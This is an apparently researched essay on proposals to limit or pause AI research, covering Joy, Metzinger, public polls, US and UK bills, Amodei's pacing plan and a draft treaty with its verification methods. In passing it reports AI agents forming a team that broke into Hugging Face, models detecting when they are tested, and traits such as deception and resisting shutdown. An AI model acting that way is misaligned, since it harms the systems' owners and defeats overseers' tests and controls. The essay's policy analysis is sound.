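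His list also included genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. All three, he argued, could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can spread around the world. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and well-guarded secrets, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do what once only a state could. Keeping AI under perfect control does not remove this danger, and a chatbot that obediently answers every question about pathogens makes it worse.

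Joy considered building defences against each technology, but thought the defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he called relinquishment. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then turned this into a general ban. He proposed that scientists adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk.

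*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply by a co-founder of Extropy magazine, places Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who attack the pursuit of knowledge. The comparison may be a fair warning about who would enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is safe.

A better objection is that Joy's precedent doesn't fit his proposal to limit knowledge itself. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued research in microbiology. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, because people who make vaccines need to understand the germs. A limit on that knowledge could prevent defensive work as well as weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

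More recent events offer a closer precedent. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. So scientists can give up a line of research, at least when they can describe the danger precisely and have little to lose. Strong AI is a harder case because its dangers are more disputed and companies expect to make a lot of money from it.

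Joy's forecasts also show how hard it is to decide which knowledge to give up. He thought the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, would quite likely come within 20 years, but it hasn't. His guess that computers powerful enough for intelligent robots would exist by 2030 looks far better.

### Machines that might suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a limit for the machines' own sake. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, argues roughly as follows:

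1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could increase it enormously and irreversibly.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness, nor of what suffering would be in a machine.
4. Running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical.

Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or "indirectly and knowingly risks" it. He also wants governments and scientists to fund research into artificial suffering, and its results could end the ban early, extend it or narrow it to particular kinds of system.

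The second premise rests on numbers. Metzinger estimates that at most a few million people will be directly responsible for whether conscious machines appear, but those machines could one day far outnumber humans. Companies might profit from the machines' suffering. If a system learned faster when it felt pain it couldn't switch off, firms that built such systems would outcompete firms that didn't.

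Metzinger names four conditions a system must meet to suffer. For a warehouse robot to suffer from a crushed arm, it must first be conscious. It must also have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the damage as its own. It must want the experience to end. Finally, it must be unable to recognise the experience as a representation inside its own system, just as someone looking through a clean window doesn't notice the glass. If engineers could block any one of these conditions, the robot couldn't suffer. Metzinger thinks meeting all four is enough reason to treat a system with moral care, though he doesn't claim that it guarantees suffering.

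Metzinger doesn't list high intelligence among the conditions for suffering, so even a fairly stupid robot might suffer intensely. His ban would therefore cover different machines from a ban on superintelligence.

A ban on knowingly risking the creation of a conscious machine could reward companies for not investigating whether their models might be conscious. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that describes their moral status as deeply uncertain. A prosecutor might treat that as an admission that the company knowingly takes this risk, while a rival that had never raised the question would have an easier defence.

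Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that Metzinger makes a category error by assuming that what is true of living minds would also be true of imaginary machines. Krzanowski attributes to him the claim that any conscious system will suffer as people do, but Metzinger writes that self-conscious beings who don't suffer are easy to conceive of, and that machine suffering could be very unlike ours. It's also normal to make rules about things that don't exist yet. Regulators, for example, assess a nuclear reactor's design before anyone builds it. Krzanowski's stronger objection is that a worldwide ban needs better support than speculation.

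The fourth premise is weaker than Metzinger acknowledges. If nobody can calculate the risk that machines will be miserable, nobody can calculate the chance that they will be happy either, and a ban would prevent both. Metzinger answers that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He also assumes, later in the paper, that the selves of almost all conscious human beings produce more suffering than joy over a lifetime. Readers who think most human lives are worth living have less reason to fear creating new minds. They might still accept a temporary ban, since a delay wouldn't harm machines that don't exist yet and a mistake could be permanent. But Metzinger concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

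Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, reaches a similar conclusion without needing a theory of consciousness. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, whose title she has since regretted, she argues that because people design robots, they decide whether anyone will owe a robot anything, and that they should make sure nobody does. For example, if a robot's memory is always backed up elsewhere, a firefighter never has to hesitate between saving the robot and saving a person.

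Metzinger wants to stop a kind of research until people know more, while Bryson wants a lasting rule for designers. Her rule is less restrictive because designers could still build useful machines, but it works only if they can tell what they are making. If consciousness turned out to be a by-product of ordinary training, developers could break the rule unintentionally, and owners would have a strong incentive not to find out. Backing up a robot would protect its memories but would not prevent pain.

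### What people know about machine consciousness in 2026

Scientists still can't settle whether any AI system is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked several systems against 14 indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle denied.

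What chatbots say about themselves is poor evidence of whether they have minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares people who perceive a mind behind fluent text to people who see faces in clouds. ELIZA's users made this mistake with a program that only rearranged their own words. Modern models are far more convincing, but Freire and colleagues point out that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They don't conclude that everyone who attributes mental states to AI is wrong, and they want researchers to examine each supposed capacity separately. For instance, a system could plan well without feeling anything.

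In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly as an easy precaution in case the models have welfare. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, took a position close to Bryson's, arguing that developers should avoid building AI that even seems conscious because people would start campaigning for its rights.

### Does concern for machines come at people's expense?

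In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue that robots are artefacts through which people act, and aren't the kind of thing that could have rights. They call robot rights a first-world problem. While academics debate it, biased software, the exploitation of workers behind supposedly automatic systems and the erosion of privacy hurt the people with the least power. Talk of responsible robots can also let the people who design and sell the machines escape blame.

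This applies the distraction argument to machine suffering, and its force depends on their first claim. If machines can't suffer, time spent on their welfare is wasted. But if some of them can, they are among the victims, and the suffering of others is not reason enough alone to dismiss them.

Caring about one group also doesn't have to mean caring less about another. In 1874 a charity worker in New York could not get the authorities to rescue Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl whose guardians beat her, so the worker went to Henry Bergh, the founder of an animal protection society. Bergh's lawyer took the case to court, and the two men then helped found the first society for protecting children from cruelty. Political scientists Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino found in 2019 that Americans who support animal rights are also more likely to support rights for disadvantaged people. That correlation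 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two concerns compete, though it can't show that one causes the other.

Birhane and van Dijk are right that time and money are more limited than sympathy. The more time an ethics committee spends on one subject, the less it has for others. Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, where artificial suffering was one of his concerns. He reports that the group removed it from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw long-term risks as a threat to their marketing. That is one participant's account, but it hardly suggests that concern for machines was taking time or money away from other subjects.

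A ban like Metzinger's could even appeal to someone who wants human welfare to come first, because without machines that might suffer, people would not have to divide their care between machines and humans.

### Who agreed to this?

Medical researchers must ask patients before experimenting on them. Supporters of the consent argument think that AI developers owe the public something similar, because strong AI would affect the work, politics and perhaps the survival of people who had no say in building it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for developing superintelligence. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can't give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

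Society could also arrive at strong AI without anyone deciding or voting to do so. Joy reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He condemns Kaczynski's crimes but was troubled by the reasoning in the passage, in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide".

Several pollsters have asked what the public wants. Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked them to choose between rules and speed. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, and the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, asked about AI that can feel.

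| Pollster | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed |
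| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should developers build superhuman AI, and under what conditions? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Part of a series with 3,500 US respondents | Do you support a ban on developing sentient AI? | 69% in favour |

(The questions are in shortened form.)

Americans plainly want AI developers to be more careful, but it's less clear that they want a ban. Someone can feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still not want to stop it, and the 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would welcome it once it was safe. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the limit it asked about. Gallup did mention slower development as a drawback, but none of the four questions described how a delay might affect people, such as by making a cancer drug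 arrive ten years late. On the other hand, all four polls were taken before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made people warier.

Americans also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. In early 2025, Pew asked its question of more than 28,000 adults in 24 other countries. Across all 25 countries, including the United States, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, and in South Korea it was only 16%.

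The main difficulty with the consent argument is that nobody asked the public about the printing press or the car either. If every person had a veto, no large change could happen, including limits on AI. A patient who hopes that AI will find a treatment for her disease hasn't agreed to wait. Defenders can answer that voters were able to regulate cars after seeing what they did, but might not get the chance to do the same with strong AI. That is a good answer, but it depends on the fear of losing control.

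Without the fear of losing control, the need for consent is a reason to make the decision about strong AI publicly, but it does little to settle what the decision should be. Elected governments usually make such choices on behalf of people who disagree. If a legislature debated strong AI openly and voted to let companies build it, someone who cared only about consent would have little to object to, at least in that country.

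## What would the proposed limits forbid?

The proposed limits range from an unenforceable promise to a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The main ones are below, mildest first.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would decide | What would end the limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing, though companies promise controls and audits | Each company | A company's change of mind | Signed, voluntary |
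| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government, with other states | Left open | A request with no legal force |
| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Training or releasing frontier models that fail tests, and using a much stronger model to build the next one straight away | Government or licensed testers | Better safety, or the end of a 60-to-90-day wait | An outline, which Anthropic follows in part |
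| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | At least six months | Never adopted |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | A statement with no legal force |
| Alex Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Developing superintelligence | Parliament | A later Act of Parliament | Lacks government support |
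| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI for a time | A new federal department | Repeal for the ban, new safety rules for the pause | Not passed |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will run "robust internal controls", work with an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from hacking.

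None of this forbids anything that was previously legal. Breaking into computers was already a crime, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the board can still let training continue. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

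The accord has the advantage of speed, since companies can start before Congress agrees on anything, and the audits may turn up evidence that legislators need later. It says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump seems less keen on a law, since he promised the same day to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

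An executive order from June takes a similar approach to releases. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government can review a frontier model for up to 30 days before its public release, but only if the developer volunteers. A month is a significant delay in this industry, so the developers who most need a review have the most reason to skip it. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre welcomed the order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

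### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They left open when those tools should be used.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an essay nearly the same title that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. A sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the plan, describes five requirements for companies at or near the frontier:

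- They would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
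- They could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

This is much stricter than what Anthropic wanted in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have required developers to publish test results and risk reports and bring in an independent evaluator. That evaluator could have written reports that embarrassed a company but, unlike a tester with the new powers, could not have stopped a training run.

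The waiting period is the most original part, and a little arithmetic gives a rough idea of what it would do. Research carries on during the wait, but with the older model. If research runs at speed *s*₁ with the older model and *s*₂ with the new one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂) days

compared with using the new model at once. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If it would make research ten times faster, the same wait costs 81 days, and if it is no better at research than the old one, the wait costs nothing. So the rule does most when self-improvement is speeding up, which is when Amodei wants it to.

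The delay can't be longer than the wait, though, and Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, even two weeks without AI help would set Anthropic back only about a week. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

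The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurd. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI systems can fully improve themselves, six more generations of models will pass before a critical point. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 90 days could add about a year and a half.

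Whether a year and a half would be enough depends on how much safety work is left. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair and central to judging the plan, because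 waits of two or three months make sense only if people can solve the remaining problems in months.

If the wait applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, a company could avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones. To close this loophole, a regulator would need to compare each model with the last one that triggered a wait, not the one just before it.

Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September call within hours, Parekh writes, though Huang of Nvidia dissented. His proposals for Congress have had a "chilly" reception, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, and some critics suspect that companies like Anthropic would gain from such rules. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of some kind of law, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic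 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### The six-month pause of 2023

The 2023 letter went further than Amodei's plan, calling for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every important developer. A bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reproduces this wording. If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

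The limit at GPT-4 was hard to follow because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computation went into it. The letter also carried no penalty, and governments did not step in when the laboratories ignored it. Musk, who had signed, founded xAI the same year. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

Companies have instead promised to stop later, if the risks become serious enough. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September 2026, cites several of these promises. In 2023 Anthropic said that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outran its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development in similar circumstances. According to the release, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That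 is less true than it was, since OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns later that month and Anthropic has delayed its next one. But each company still judges for itself whether its condition has been met, and a company that is behind its competitors has a strong motive to decide that it hasn't.

### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, calls for both scientific consensus and public support before anyone lifts the prohibition. The ban would stay in place if scientists were still divided or voters opposed lifting it.

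But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Hinton and LeCun have looked at much the same evidence for years without agreeing, so requiring near-unanimity could make the ban permanent. A looser standard would be easy to abuse, because a government eager to build superintelligence could pick a friendly panel and call its report a consensus. The statement also doesn't specify which country's public would have to give its support, and South Koreans are much less worried than Americans.

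The evidence is a harder problem, because scientists would have to agree that people can control a machine that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but a sceptic could always reply that a superintelligence would behave differently. Regulators approve reactor designs before anyone builds them, but they can rely on well-tested physics, and there's no comparable theory of how a mind much cleverer than ours would behave.

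It would be unfair to expect a statement this short to name a judge and a voting rule, and if it had, Bannon and Hinton would probably not both have signed it. No government has enacted the ban, and anyone drafting a law to do so would have to fill these gaps.

### The British and American bills

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who isn't a minister, and few such bills become law without the government's help. Most frontier companies are American or Chinese, but a British ban could still have a practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

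The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, is much more detailed. It would create a cabinet-level department to write safety rules and monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means the state dissolves the business. The department would work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

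Several AI company employees back the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach". Others object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar tells those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reports.

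The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. The sponsors can reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, but Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

### What would the American ban catch?

Opponents of a superintelligence ban argue that nobody can define the thing to be banned. The American bill is a good place to check, because its sponsors have published a definition in their summary. There are two ways for AI to qualify:

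- The ability test covers a system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level.
- The takeover test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill also bans systems with the "precursor" traits described earlier, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Here is how three kinds of system fare under a plain reading of all this:

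| System | Ability test | Takeover test | Precursor traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Caught, if the standard is an ordinary adult | Probably not caught | Probably caught |
| A chess engine | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| A team of specialised agents | Caught only if the team counts as one system | Depends on what the team can do together | Caught if any member has a trait |

Astra can do circuit design and mathematics that most adults can't. Toby Walsh may be right that it still fails at some trivial things, but that wouldn't help OpenAI's legal defence much, because the test covers a broad range of tasks, not every task. The defence would be stronger if "human" meant the best expert in each field, but the summary doesn't define the term.

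The sponsors probably don't intend to ban Astra. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the bill has a separate category of advanced AI that developers could deploy once the new department approved it. If today's best models already counted as superintelligence, that category would be almost empty, and courts usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless. If the sponsors don't intend to ban Astra, though, "match" is the wrong word. The September press release uses "surpass" instead, and both Fortune and Roll Call describe the bill as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. That wording would allow a machine that only equals people, but it would still cover Astra if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, since Astra exceeds most of us at a great many things.

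The definition correctly excludes chess engines. Stockfish, a free program, would beat the world champion in virtually every game, but it can't do anything else, and nobody could easily adapt it to do legal work, for example. The words "or tasks" are a minor problem because they could cover an ordinary spreadsheet program, which outperforms people at hundreds of different calculations. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to charge its makers, but a careful drafter would still remove the words.

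As written, the precursor list could cover more narrow programs than the definition of superintelligence does. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, which requires bluffing. If bluffing counts as the capacity to deceive humans, the bill would ban Pluribus. The ban on systems that can modify their own functions could likewise cover any coding agent that can edit the software it runs on. A court might read both traits more narrowly, and the department could clarify them.

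Teams of agents are the hardest case. A company might rent out several hundred agents, including one for contracts, one for accounts and one for programming, none of which can do another's job. Each is narrow AI, but a customer who connects them has a team that can do most office work as well as a skilled person. The ability test covers "an artificial intelligence system", in the singular, so the company could say that it never built a banned one. The takeover test covers "systems", so a prosecutor could more easily apply it to the team, but it requires a much greater danger.

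It would also be unclear whom to punish. The customer may have connected legal parts without knowing that the resulting system was banned. A team of agents can also form without anyone deciding to build it, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents ran on frontier models, each of which might fall under the ability test, but a future team might be made of weaker parts that individually would not.

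A law can be vague and still work. Legislatures forbid reckless driving without listing every reckless act, and courts work out the details. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it prohibits, and a possible 20-year sentence makes clarity more important. The sponsors say the prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but there is no agreed way to measure cognitive performance.

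The new department could publish a set of tests and pass marks before it punished anyone. The ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues is an obvious starting point, and a law could set the limit at, for example, 90%. A developer might then stay below the limit by leaving out long-term memory, which is worth 10% of the score, and a customer could add it afterwards. The sponsors seem to have foreseen something like this, because their definition includes systems that people can "easily" modify. They would still have to define "easily", including whether it covers a change that takes three engineers a month.

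## Could limits on AI research be enforced?

A British or American ban would apply only in that country, but a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone. The most detailed plan for a worldwide limit is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They admit that governments currently lack the political will to sign it. Even if governments wanted the treaty, they would have to catch anyone who broke it.

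### How the draft treaty would work

Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power, better algorithms and better data. Computing power is the easiest to police, because AI chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

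The treaty would therefore start with chips. Owners would have 120 days to put their powerful clusters in declared facilities. This would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring power use or re-running some of the declared work. They would also track new chips from the factory.

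The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

- Below 10^22, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.
- For models that already existed when the treaty began, further training above 10^23 would be illegal.

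These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models under the limits.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, produces better AI chips, or finds ways to spread training across small sites that inspectors don't monitor. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding new drugs, would stay legal. A technical body would settle borderline cases.

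The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could add members later. If the council suspected cheating, it could demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. That is a serious weakness, although each country would still have its spies and satellites, and a veto would look very suspicious.

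Governments would respond to violations with sanctions first. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military strikes against data centres, even in countries that had never signed the agreement.

The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would build the system. As with the Statement on Superintelligence, experts would have to judge methods that nobody could test on an actual superintelligence. But the treaty at least makes clear who decides, since the United States and China would both have to agree.

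### One company under the treaty

Pennine AI is a fictional company in Leeds with 60 employees and 400 H100s. Because its cluster is fairly small, it has to move the chips to a larger, monitored data centre. It then considers six projects. The times below assume that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Project | Operations | Time on 400 chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
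| Run its existing customer-service chatbot | No training | None | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Train a program to read X-rays | 5 × 10^21 | 3.5 hours | Allowed without approval |
| Train a translation model | 3 × 10^23 | 9 days | Needs approval |
| Give an old, freely available model more training | 2 × 10^23 | 6 days | Banned |
| Train a new general-purpose model | 2 × 10^24 | 2 months | Banned |
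| Test a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models | 10^20 | 4 minutes | Banned |

For the translation model, Pennine would have to provide its code, an estimate of the number of operations and supervised access to its data. Inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They couldn't take data away, but Pennine, a British company, would still be showing trade secrets to officials from two foreign governments, either of which could refuse permission.

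The old model might already be close to the frontier, so a little more training could make it dangerous. That is why Pennine can't train it further, even though doing so would take less computation than training the translation model.

The last project would be the hardest to police. An engineer could run the test at home in under two weeks on a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second. It would be illegal for her to search for a better method, but chip inspectors probably wouldn't notice. If she found one by accident, she would have to report it through a secure channel.

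### Could inspectors detect forbidden research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at how governments might catch that engineer or a secret laboratory. Scher collected possible methods from arms control, related fields and current AI development, kept the 28 most promising, and ranked them within four groups by informally weighing costs against benefits. Nobody tested the methods for the study, and Scher co-wrote the treaty, so the study isn't an independent check on whether the treaty would work.

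| Target | Number of methods | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | AI tools that review code for violations | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

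Five of the 28 don't really verify anything. Teaching researchers the rules, for example, might prevent violations but wouldn't reveal any.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would do most to expose secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty could offer similar rewards and asylum. For known companies, he prefers automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. He also values checking training runs for unfamiliar methods. A team might secretly invent a better algorithm on hidden chips, but the team would be caught if it tried to use it on a large monitored cluster.

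Other methods are much weaker. Signed statements from employees that their company was following the rules would be useless against a competent cheat. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but the results could justify only a closer look, partly because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

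Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and warns that governments could misuse some of the other methods for political repression, but he doesn't rate the methods by how intrusive they are. The most intrusive are probably the software that would monitor researchers' computers and the inspection of what people type into chatbots.

The evidence he gives that should most worry the treaty's supporters is a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett. Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 unmonitored, so someone breaking it could do much of the forbidden research on a legal cluster.

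A ban could still have a large effect, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level. But that depends on people doing the research. If AI agents did it instead, a secret project would need little besides chips, and fewer people could expose it.

Part of the treaty is already dated. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, AI systems didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. METR's findings at Anthropic show that this has changed. Inspectors would now have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as stop companies from training new ones, and Scher and his co-authors expected the monitoring to be much harder.

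### Why a fixed threshold loses force

A limit of 10^24 operations for training an AI model would allow better models every year, because the same number of operations keeps producing better results. The limit of 150 kilotons that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to for underground nuclear tests in 1974 doesn't have this problem, since an explosion of that size is as big today as it was then.

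Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on the number of training operations *F* like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much more computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same ability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times fewer operations. The central estimates were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a factor of about 6. At that rate, an ability that takes six million operations to reach one year would take about one million the next.

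That figure is very uncertain. The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. A second way of measuring progress gave about 9. The treaty relied on an older estimate of 3.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and the sixfold gain continues. The last column shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need to train it.

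| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
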